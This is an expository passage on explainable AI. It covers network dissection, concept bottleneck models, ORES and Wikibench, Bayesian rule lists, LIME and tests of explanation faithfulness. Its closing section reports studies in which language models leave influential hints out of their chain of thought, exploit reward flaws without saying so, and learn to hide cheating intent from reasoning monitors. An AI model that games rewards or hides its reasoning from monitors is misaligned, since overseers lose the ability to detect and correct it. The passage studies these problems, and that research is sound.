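3. For each unit they find the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all places in the whole collection. They enlarge the map of responses to the size of the image and keep the regions above that level.
4. They compare these regions with the labelled regions for every concept. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts added up over all the relevant images.
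5. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

That last threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,100, and the two overlap on 100. Together they cover 2,000 pixels, so the score is 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05. If no other concept scores higher, the method labels the unit "wheel", although 90% of the area the unit responds to contains no wheel. Zhou and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore sound for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it is a much weaker basis for telling an analyst that the model detected wheels.

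Zhou and colleagues also checked the names with people. Paid online raters saw fifteen image patches for each unit and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. In the last of the five layers tested in AlexNet, an early image network, 194 of 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. The automatic names also did best in this layer and were less apt for textures and for earlier layers. Sometimes the human and automatic names for a unit differed. The algorithm labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and it matched "chequered" to a unit that people thought detected windows. An analyst who believes that a unit detects crosswalks will not expect it to react to a striped awning.

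Even an accurate network may have few units that people can name. In one experiment, the researchers rotated a layer mathematically, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information and distinguished images equally well, but fewer of its units matched a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the list of concepts is another limit, because a unit that detects something sensible will score badly if the list doesn't include it.

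Elsewhere in the programme, Charles River Analytics let users define the concepts, then included and removed each one to see how the network's behaviour changed. This procedure tests whether a concept influenced the output, which a label from network dissection does not show. Another team, at Oregon State University, trained a small set of features to capture the logic of a network's decisions and asked experts to write descriptions of them.

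### What people gained from the common words

Ferguson and colleagues ran several studies in which people received explanations in familiar words or pictures. In one, people learned to tell similar species of bird apart. When they chose wrongly, the system showed them which small region of the picture would have to change to turn one species into the other. These learners later identified 78.8% of the birds in new pictures, compared with 74.3% for people who had seen ordinary heat maps, which only highlight the regions that mattered to the model, and 71.1% for people who had seen no explanations. Seeing the difference between species evidently helped people learn about birds, but they did not necessarily learn anything about the model.

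In another study, the team explored a question-answering system's results and wrote four rules by hand in everyday English. If the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, the system is almost always right. If it has to read letters or numbers, it is almost always wrong. It usually gets "how many" questions right when the answer is two and wrong otherwise. In all other cases, people should use their judgement and remember that the system is right slightly more often than not. About 200 people predicted whether the system would answer correctly with these rules in front of them, and about 200 others did so without them. Accuracy was 63.9% with the rules and 61.4% without. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though the rules were true and plainly worded, perhaps because too many questions fell under the last rule.

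A shared vocabulary helped even less when people had to act on it. Participants saw one picture of, say, a new type of aircraft and chose which of five features the detector should count most strongly against a match. They chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their wrong choices hurt the detector so much that its F1 score, which combines missed targets and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by only 0.006 on average. Ferguson and colleagues add that people who knew the system seemed to do better than newcomers.

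The team had more success when it showed people what the system was about to do. A navigation program had to follow written directions through a building, and people chose one of its five best candidate routes. Scored on how closely the route matched the directions, the program got 60.2% alone and 69.0% with a person choosing. Always choosing the best of the five would have scored 84.6%. Showing people the routes may have worked better partly because a route drawn through a building needs no agreed vocabulary.

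### Modelling what the user believes

A word is shared only if the speaker has some idea of how the listener understands it. The team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) therefore gave its system a representation of the user's beliefs, including beliefs about the system. Psychologists call the human ability to represent other people's beliefs theory of mind.

In UCLA's design, as Gunning and Aha describe it, a "performer" does the task and an "explainer" talks to the user. The performer builds a parse graph, a diagram that breaks a scene down into objects, parts, actions and causes. The explainer infers what the user wants and finds the relevant part of the graph. It can describe how the parts make up the whole, what would have happened under different conditions, or the expected gain from the system's choice. The team at Berkeley drew a related distinction between "reflexive"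 explanations, which come straight from the model, and "rational" ones, which depend on an estimate of what the user believes.

In *X-ToM* (2019), Arjun Akula and the UCLA team tested the approach on recognising objects, actions and body poses in images. The user sees a blurred image and asks questions about it, and the system, which has the sharp version, replies by revealing small patches. A question about the left arm suggests that the user has already found the person, so the next patch can show something else. Akula and colleagues report that their explanations did significantly better than existing methods on trust, reliance and satisfaction. The result favours dialogue, but how much the model of the user's beliefs contributed is less clear. Someone who can ask questions learns more than someone looking at a fixed heat map, even if the system answering them doesn't model their beliefs.

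The conversation has since become much easier to build. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) adapts the military practice of reviewing an exercise afterwards. A person works with an AI agent, then types questions about what happened in their own words. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to produce text, answers from records of what the agent observed and did. The person and agent then repeat the work and review. Users don't have to learn a fixed vocabulary, but people first had to annotate the agent's details in text files, so someone still chose terms for how it works. In *Large Improved Human-Machine Collaboration through Explainable AI and Transparent Value Alignment*, an undated project description from the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, the US Air Force and MIT propose that the person and the machine refine the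 concepts behind explanations together, over many rounds.

### Building a model out of named concepts

Designers can require a network to use named concepts instead of searching for concepts in a finished network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues train a two-stage model that first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the output from that list alone. The concepts include bone spurs for X-rays of arthritic knees and wing colour for photographs of birds. Koh and colleagues found that these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on both tasks, and that accuracy improved significantly when someone corrected concepts the model had got wrong.

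The analyst's two trucks show how such a correction works. Suppose the model scores three concepts from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results to a starting value of −3. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Model's detection | After the analyst's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People carrying crates | 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Open tailgate | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trucks close together | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
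| Total, including −3 | | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Probability of loading | | 96% | 40% |

The last row gives the probability, calculated from the total *s* with the standard formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). The analyst looks at the footage, sees that the "crates" are shadows, and sets that concept to zero. The probability falls from 96% to 40%, which removes the flag if the system flags everything above 50%. With an ordinary network, the analyst could only have rejected the flag. The correction applies only to this clip, so the model may mistake shadows for crates again.

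The method needs training examples with labels for every concept as well as for the answer, which is expensive. It also assumes that the concepts cover everything useful, but the best clue to loading might be a pattern in the ground around the trucks that analysts have no word for. A strict bottleneck discards that pattern and may lose accuracy, while a looser one can hide it in the scores for other concepts. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information unrelated to their names. For example, a score of 0.83 for "crates" instead of 0.85 might encode something about the ground, and an analyst who corrects the score would unknowingly delete that information.

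Raytheon BBN's team tried a gentler way to steer a network towards human concepts. People marked the regions of an image that mattered for answering a question, and training encouraged the network to rely on the same regions. With only 6% of the training images marked, the network reached 46.7% accuracy on a test designed to defeat superficial shortcuts, compared with 41.2% for earlier methods on the same base network. However, the network may still detect different concepts in those regions than people do.

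### Teaching people the machine's concepts

If a model has learned a concept that people have no word for, people could try to learn it too. Chess is a good place to try this, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself rather than by imitating human games.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (*PNAS*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to learn chess concepts from AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find candidates, they compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones and searched for directions that separated the two. They kept a concept only if another AI agent could learn it from examples and use it, and only if it contained information absent from human games.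 They then selected chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve some of these positions. They next studied positions alongside AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the final round, improving by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each round had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest gain is about one more correct answer.

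The study compared the players only with their own earlier scores, so it can't rule out other explanations for the results. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may only have become more willing to consider moves that look wrong to a human. It is hard to tell which, because the concepts came without names or verbal definitions. The participants were also about as well placed to learn as anyone in the world. A loan officer lacks a champion's knowledge of patterns and has to wait longer to find out who was right, because a loan can take years to go bad.

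Been Kim worked on both the AlphaZero study and the concept bottleneck model. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), she and her co-authors, John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos, argue that people need new words for machine concepts they want to learn and for human concepts they want machines to grasp. To teach an LLM a word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it until instructions with the new word produce the intended behaviour. One of their words controlled the length of answers, and another made answers more varied.

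These first examples gave people words for ideas they already had. A follow-up later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to describe what the new words meant. Some descriptions contained words that looked irrelevant to a human reader but had much the same effect on the model as the new word when used in an instruction. A person and an LLM can evidently use the same English word differently without this showing in their conversation, which is a problem for any scheme that takes fluent conversation as proof of common ground.

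Kim, Hewitt and three other researchers also proposed "agentic interpretability" in 2025. An LLM would work out what its user knows and use this to teach the user about the model, much as UCLA's explainer was meant to do, but in open conversation. The researchers accept that such teaching is less complete than inspecting the network directly, and that it suits models that cooperate, not ones that might deceive. Users who rely on the model for all their information about it would struggle to tell which kind they have.

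### A model that a community labels

Wikipedia's volunteers check a constant stream of edits for vandalism. From 2015, a service called ORES helped them by scoring edits with machine learning. It ran on the servers of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. Aaron Halfaker, who led the development of ORES, and Stuart Geiger describe the service in *ORES: Lowering Barriers with Participatory Machine Learning in Wikipedia* (2020).

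ORES estimated separately whether an edit damaged the article and whether its author had acted in good faith. Wikipedians already made this distinction, because a clumsy newcomer may do as much damage as a vandal but should get a friendly message and another chance. Volunteers in various language communities labelled samples of edits by answering the same two questions, so the model and its users shared these terms.

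The people who built tools on top of ORES, many of them volunteers, chose the score threshold at which their tool would highlight or reverse an edit. They could query the service for the effects of a given threshold, such as how many good edits a tool would flag if it caught three-quarters of the damaging ones. A bot that reverses edits without human review needs a high threshold, but a tool that only suggests edits for a person to check can use a low one.

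Editors also disputed the scores. On the Italian Wikipedia, they collected false alarms on a public page and noticed that many involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian. The model treated it as laughter, a sign of an unserious edit, and the developers corrected this. No single user could easily have found the pattern, because it emerged only when people compared their cases.

Some disputes have no such solution, because experienced editors disagree about what counts as damage or what an author intended. A dataset with one label per edit hides this disagreement, so Tzu-Sheng Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench* to show it. Editors select edits, label them, see how others labelled them and discuss the differences. They settle on a common label, but the individual labels remain on record. In a field study on Wikipedia, participants also refined the label definitions,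 decided which edits to include and wrote the statement describing the dataset. The resulting dataset showed where the community agreed, disagreed or was unsure.

Wikibench produces data for evaluating a model rather than for training one or setting its threshold. A community can use such data to show that a model fails by the community's own standards, but whoever runs the model decides whether to act on it.

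### Users who explain the system to one another

IHMC's psychologists proposed a way for people to share explanations of a model without access to it. *Collaborative Explainable AI* (2021), by Tauseef Mamun, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller, describes a question-and-answer forum where the explanations come from users of an AI system instead of an algorithm. One user reports a strange result, another who has seen it before suggests a cause, and a third posts a workaround.

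People who write the answers may benefit as much as those who read them. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues cite educational research that found explaining something to oneself or to someone else to be an important way to learn. Forum users also tend to report failures, which people writing an official manual have reasons to play down, and they write in the terms of their own work. The security analysts who wanted to know what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations were asking for something like this.

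Because the users see only the model's inputs and outputs, they may settle on a wrong theory of how it works, and a shared mistake is harder to correct than one person's. If a bank's officers all believe that the model tends to reject self-employed applicants, they may stop submitting such applications and so never see the approvals that would prove them wrong.

### A voice or a vote

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the planner Sherry Arnstein distinguished consultation, where officials hear people's views but need not act on them, from arrangements that let people decide. The projects here raise the same question of whether people are only consulted or can decide.

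| Decision | ORES | Wikibench | Collaborative XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who says what a good answer is? | Volunteers, by labelling edits | Volunteers, who also refine the definitions | Users discuss it among themselves |
| Who decides when a score leads to action? | The makers of tools, many of them volunteers | Not part of the project | The system's owner |
| Who can change or withdraw the model? | The staff who run the service | The staff who run the model | The system's owner |

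ORES gave its community the most power, especially over thresholds, where volunteers' decisions took effect. Much of this power came from Wikipedia itself, whose communities write their own rules, can refuse to let a bot run and can build a rival tool if they dislike the existing one. An editor who distrusted ORES could ignore it, but a manager could still require a loan officer to use the score, even if the officer had the same labels, thresholds and discussion pages.

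Even on Wikipedia, the Foundation's staff kept control of the service. They later replaced ORES with a new platform and encouraged people to move to models trained on which edits other editors had reversed. Editors' judgements still shape these models through their ordinary work, but nobody asks them what they consider damage. The newcomers whose edits ORES flagged had less say from the start, since the people who label edits and build tools are mostly experienced editors.

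DARPA's teams offered their users less than this. COGLE's users could help decide what the words in an explanation meant, but the design gave them no say over the drone's priorities or whether it should fly. That may be reasonable for an operator within a chain of command. A bank that invites applicants to help reword its rejection letters gives them a similarly limited say, and they may fairly ask whether they can also object to the use of their postcode, and what happens if they do.

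## Choosing a model and checking that its explanations are true

A bank and its customers can understand a rejection letter in the same way even when it gives the wrong reason. If the letter cites missed payments when the score depended on the postcode, the applicant may spend a year repairing a payment record that made no difference. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's output. Faithful explanations are easy to produce for some models and very hard for others, so a team should work out how it will explain a model before committing to it.

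The three strategies in DARPA's call cover the main options. A team could train an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read. It could train a neural network to give reasons along with its answers, which DARPA called deep explanation. Or it could leave the model unchanged and infer an approximate explanation from its behaviour, which DARPA called model induction. The agency planned to fund all three because it saw "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and wanted future developers to have a choice.

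### A stroke model that doctors can read

DARPA's example of a simple, readable model was the Bayesian rule list. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) built one to predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors already used a hand-made score called CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. The researchers wanted a model as readable as CHADS2 but more accurate. They used the medical histories of 12,586 patients, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis.

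A rule list runs from top to bottom, and the first line that fits the patient gives the risk. This is one of the lists the method produced:

| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Disorder of the brain's blood vessels | 47.8% |
| Past "mini-stroke" | 23.8% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
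| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| None of these, and 70 or younger | 4.6% |
| None of these, and over 70 | 8.7% |

A 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke, and has neither of the conditions listed above it, gets a risk of 23.8%. The low figure for people aged 70 or younger doesn't apply, because only the first matching rule counts.

The program finds such a list in five steps:

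1. It collects conditions, singly or in pairs, that hold for at least 10% of the patients. From more than 4,000 facts about age, sex, illnesses and drugs, this left about 2,200 candidates.
2. It gives every possible list a starting probability that favours short lists. Letham and colleagues set this to expect about three rules with one condition each.
3. It multiplies the starting probability by the probability of the patients' actual outcomes under that list. An extra rule therefore has to improve the fit enough to make up for the added length.
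4. There are too many lists to score them all, so it starts from a random one and repeatedly tries moving, adding or removing a rule. It usually keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it so as not to get stuck.
5. After at least 50,000 such attempts, it picks the most probable list among those of typical length.

The risk shown on each line is close to the proportion of its patients who had strokes. If a line is the first to fit 100 patients and 47 of them had strokes, the risk is (47 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 47%. Adding the 1 and the 2 prevents a line that fits very few patients from showing an extreme risk.

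Nobody has to check whether the explanation is faithful, because the line that fits the patient is the whole reason for the prediction. But the list contains no medical reason why altered consciousness goes with strokes. The same gap frustrated Clancey's students when they read MYCIN's rules.

Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a patient who had a stroke above one who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule list scored 0.756 and CHADS2 scored 0.721. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.774. Combining the predictions of all the lists the program had sampled raised the score to 0.775, but the result was a model no one could read. In this case, using a readable model lowered the score by about 0.02.

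### A network that writes a reason for its answer

Rules about age and illness don't help much with a photograph, where the input is thousands of pixels. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to name a bird's species and write a sentence justifying the name. They wanted each sentence to fit the picture and distinguish the species from others. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes a western grebe but could also describe a Laysan albatross, and mentioning the grebe's red eye would distinguish it.

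The system first extracts features from the photograph and predicts a species. A language component then uses the features and the predicted species to write a sentence word by word. During training, this component practises predicting the next word in descriptions that people wrote for the same photographs, which keeps its sentences relevant to the picture. It also writes its own sentences, and a separate classifier guesses the species from each sentence alone. The reward increases with the probability that the classifier gives to the correct species. Training minimises the relevance loss, which comes from next-word prediction, minus λ times the reward, where λ sets how much the reward counts. The classifier was a weak guide that identified the species correctly from only 22% of new human-written descriptions, though a random guess among the 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time.

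This training does not take into account how the system recognised the bird. The system may have relied on the water in the background and would still be rewarded for mentioning the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish explanations, which describe how a network reached its output, from justifications, which state what in the picture fits the output. They chose justifications because a layperson can do little with "filter 2 has a high activation". That choice is reasonable for a birdwatcher but risky for DARPA's analyst, because a system that mistook two parked trucks for a loading activity could still write a convincing sentence about loading. Concept bottleneck models and network dissection, both covered earlier, tie words more closely to what happens inside the network.

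### Explaining a model from outside

A team that cannot change its model, perhaps because it bought the model from a supplier, can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. DARPA's example was LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME treats the model as a black box and builds a simple imitation of it, called a surrogate, that only has to match the model on inputs close to the one being explained.

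To explain the output of a model *f* for a case *x*, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* with the smallest value of

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near *x*, and π defines what counts as near. The second term is a penalty for complexity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues simply cap the number of features the surrogate may use. Suppose the model sorts messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism:

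1. LIME turns the message into a list of words that can be present or absent. With a picture, it uses patches of similar pixels.
2. It creates thousands of variants by removing words at random, and records the model's output for each.
3. It gives each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.5, a variant at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.96 and one at distance 0.8 has a weight of 0.08.
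4. It selects a handful of words and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches the model's outputs. The quantity it minimises is the squared difference between surrogate and model, multiplied by each variant's weight and added up.

The user sees the chosen words, with a bar for how strongly each one counts for or against the answer. For one such model, which classified about 94% of its test messages correctly, LIME picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second model, trained after people had removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%). A team that looked only at test accuracy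 would have wrongly picked the first model.

### How a true local explanation can mislead

A small example shows what "near the case in question" means. If a model multiplies two inputs, *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, and the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Around this point, raising *x*₁ by one adds 3 and raising *x*₂ by one adds 2, so the best linear explanation is 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 6.

| Inputs | Model | Explanation | Error |
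|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2.1, 3.1) | 6.51 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| (4, 5) | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The error is (*x*₁ − 2) × (*x*₂ − 3), so it is zero when only one input changes, however far, and grows quickly when both change. An applicant who follows such an explanation by paying off a debt and moving house may get a result that the explanation did not predict.

The explanation also makes *x*₁ look more important than *x*₂. At (5, 2) the order reverses, because raising *x*₁ by one adds 2 and raising *x*₂ by one adds 5. A loan officer who took one applicant's explanation as the bank's general policy would be wrong about which factor matters more for another applicant.

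Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the case being explained, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest estimating how well the linear explanation fits the model there and showing the estimate to the user. The choice of features can also rule out a true explanation. If a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why, because the tint is everywhere.

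LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting the surrogate. It is therefore sensible to run the method several times and report only reasons that recur. Even stable methods can give different explanations from each other. According to Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, the explanations from LIME and the popular alternative SHAP can differ yet both be faithful, because the methods rest on different assumptions. A company could therefore pick whichever explanation made an unfair decision look fair.

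### Whether accuracy has to suffer

DARPA's call to bidders assumed that more explainable models are usually less accurate. A widely copied chart from the programme shows deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls the chart fictional because no data went into it and its axes have no units. Rudin, who helped to develop the stroke model, argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as medical records or loan files.

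One of Rudin's examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models, noticing errors in the data, fixing them and training again. A readable model can end up more accurate because people can see what is wrong with it. Another example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes is just as accurate. Having more inputs also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one mistake.

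Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a surrogate that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten may be wrong, and the user can't tell which. Even when a surrogate matches the model's outputs, it may rely on different features. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. A surrogate that used race could imitate the model quite well and lead a judge to believe that the model uses race when it doesn't. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS.

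One reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, as the multiplication example shows, provided that it states the range in which it holds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues value methods that work on any model because a team can use them to compare candidates, including kinds of model nobody has invented yet. If a black box is already in use, a rough explanation that exposes a dependence on "Posting" is also better than none.

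Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, and claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. DARPA's two users work mainly with footage and sensor data, where her case is weakest. A bank, by contrast, should train a readable model first, see how much accuracy the best black box adds on the same applications, and use the black box only if the gain is worth losing the explanations. The stroke study supports testing on real data, since its results did not fully match DARPA's chart. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.767, while the more opaque support vector machine scored 0.753.

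### Using explanations to correct the model

By the end of the programme, DARPA's managers were less sure of the tension they had assumed between performance and explainability. In the 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, the programme's second manager, labels the chart "notional" and reports that explainable AI "can improve ML performance", citing a method called Guided Zoom as evidence.

*Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) chooses among an image classifier's top few guesses, which often include the correct answer. For each guess, it finds the patch of the picture that most supports that guess. A second network, trained on patches from images the classifier got right, then classifies each patch. The method blacks out the patch, finds the next most important one, and repeats this once more. It adds up all the results, giving less weight to later patches, and the class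 with the highest total becomes the new answer.

| Test images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| 200 species of bird | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| 120 breeds of dog | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 variants of aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

These are Turek's figures. Bargal and colleagues report slightly higher ones for dogs and aircraft, 88.4% and 89.1%. The method removed between a tenth and a sixth of the errors, which is a useful gain but weak evidence about explainability. No person looked at the patches, so the experiment did not test whether anyone understood the classifier better. The improved system also uses an extra network and does more computation on each image, which may explain some of the gain.

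The method can also accept bad evidence, because it counts evidence as good if it resembles the evidence behind correct answers in training. Ribeiro and colleagues once deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. Guided Zoom would probably have counted the snow as good evidence, because snow had led to the right answer every time.

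### Three ways to check an explanation

Bove and colleagues argue that a team should check an explanation's faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without recruiting users. The race example shows why comparing the surrogate's outputs with the model's is not enough, and why the checker has to change something and observe the effect.

The simplest check is to delete the facts an explanation lists. If a model gives a loan application a 90% risk of default and the explanation lists three facts, removing them should lower the predicted risk much more than removing three facts at random. *RISE* (2018), by Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko, applies this check to pictures by deleting pixels in order of claimed importance and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls. But if two facts carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing even though the model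 uses it. Also, a picture with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, which may itself lower the model's confidence. To avoid this second problem, Sara Hooker and colleagues retrained the network after each deletion in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and found that several popular methods chose pixels no better than chance. But a retrained network is a different model, so their test shows which pixels contain information more clearly than it shows which ones the original network used.

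Another check is to replace the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers. An explanation of what the model learned should then change completely. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this layer by layer in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that were then the standard way to explain image networks. Some methods produced different maps, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps after the network's upper layers had lost everything they had learned. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which look sensible to people whatever the network is doing.

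Rudin describes a similar case, in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike. Developers who show only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Passing the scrambling test is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

The third check is to change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If a letter gives a low salary as the reason for a refusal, the bank can raise the salary in the file, change nothing else and run the model again. This is easy with a loan file but harder with video, because the explanation refers to things like clothing but the model's input is pixels. Charles River Analytics, one of DARPA's teams, dealt with this by building a separate causal model from variables that people can understand, such as a pedestrian's height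 and the colour of the clothes.

When we already know how a model works, we can check an explanation of it directly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any decision, then tested whether LIME could find those words. It found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people rarely need it for those.

### When the model has no reason worth giving

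Charles River's team found that an explanation can fail because of the model it explains. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent the team trained by reinforcement learning to play *Amidar*, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished most or all of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment, which looked skilful.

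The team wanted to produce explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy". This implies that the agent would have carried on if the enemy had not been there, so the team removed the enemy to check, but the agent's reactions followed no consistent pattern. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation method. They ran the game with fewer enemies, with parts of the board already covered, and with the player in a different place. None of these changes should have made the game harder, but the score fell sharply every time. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing among them. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says to, and doesn't know what to do if the scene changes.

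They call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable". Strictly speaking, one could faithfully explain an action by saying that the agent had learned this move for this screen, but that explanation would be useless to an operator planning a new mission.

Other algorithms had the same weakness to different degrees. The team compared DQN, the method it had used first, with a newer one called PPO on a game with many versions of each level. After training on 10,000 versions, PPO handled 90% of new ones and DQN 80%. In tests of balancing a pole from unfamiliar starting positions, PPO succeeded 92% of the time and DQN 82%. A team that plans to explain an agent should therefore first test it on slightly altered situations and, if small changes ruin its performance, fix it before designing an interface for it.

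### Models that explain themselves in words

A large language model (LLM) can explain any of its answers in fluent prose. Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This is text generated by the network, not a record of the program's steps like MYCIN's trace, so it may omit something that influenced the answer.

Suppose a loan officer gives an LLM an application containing a note that says the manager would prefer a refusal. The LLM recommends refusal, and its chain of thought discusses only the applicant's salary. To check whether the note mattered, a tester can delete it and run the application again. If the recommendation changes, the note was a cause, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models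 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Newer models write much longer chains of thought, which researchers hoped would be more complete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the developer Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Developers have since replaced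 these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a buyer can repeat the hint test on any LLM that shows its reasoning.

The figures are low partly because the tests used simple hints, which an LLM can follow without writing anything down. On tasks that are too hard to do in one go, it has to use the written steps, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing on such tasks unless they received substantial help.

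Reading a model's reasoning also catches misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. They then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Training a model to write nicer reasoning can therefore make that reasoning useless for detecting misbehaviour.

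Chains of thought may not stay readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several leading developers called the ability to read them "fragile" and asked companies to track it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the same year that, in its reasoning, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "watchers" in odd ways that were hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It tested whether models can reshape their reasoning on request, for example by solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. A model that can hardly control its reasoning when asked is less likely to be able to disguise it, though larger models did somewhat better.

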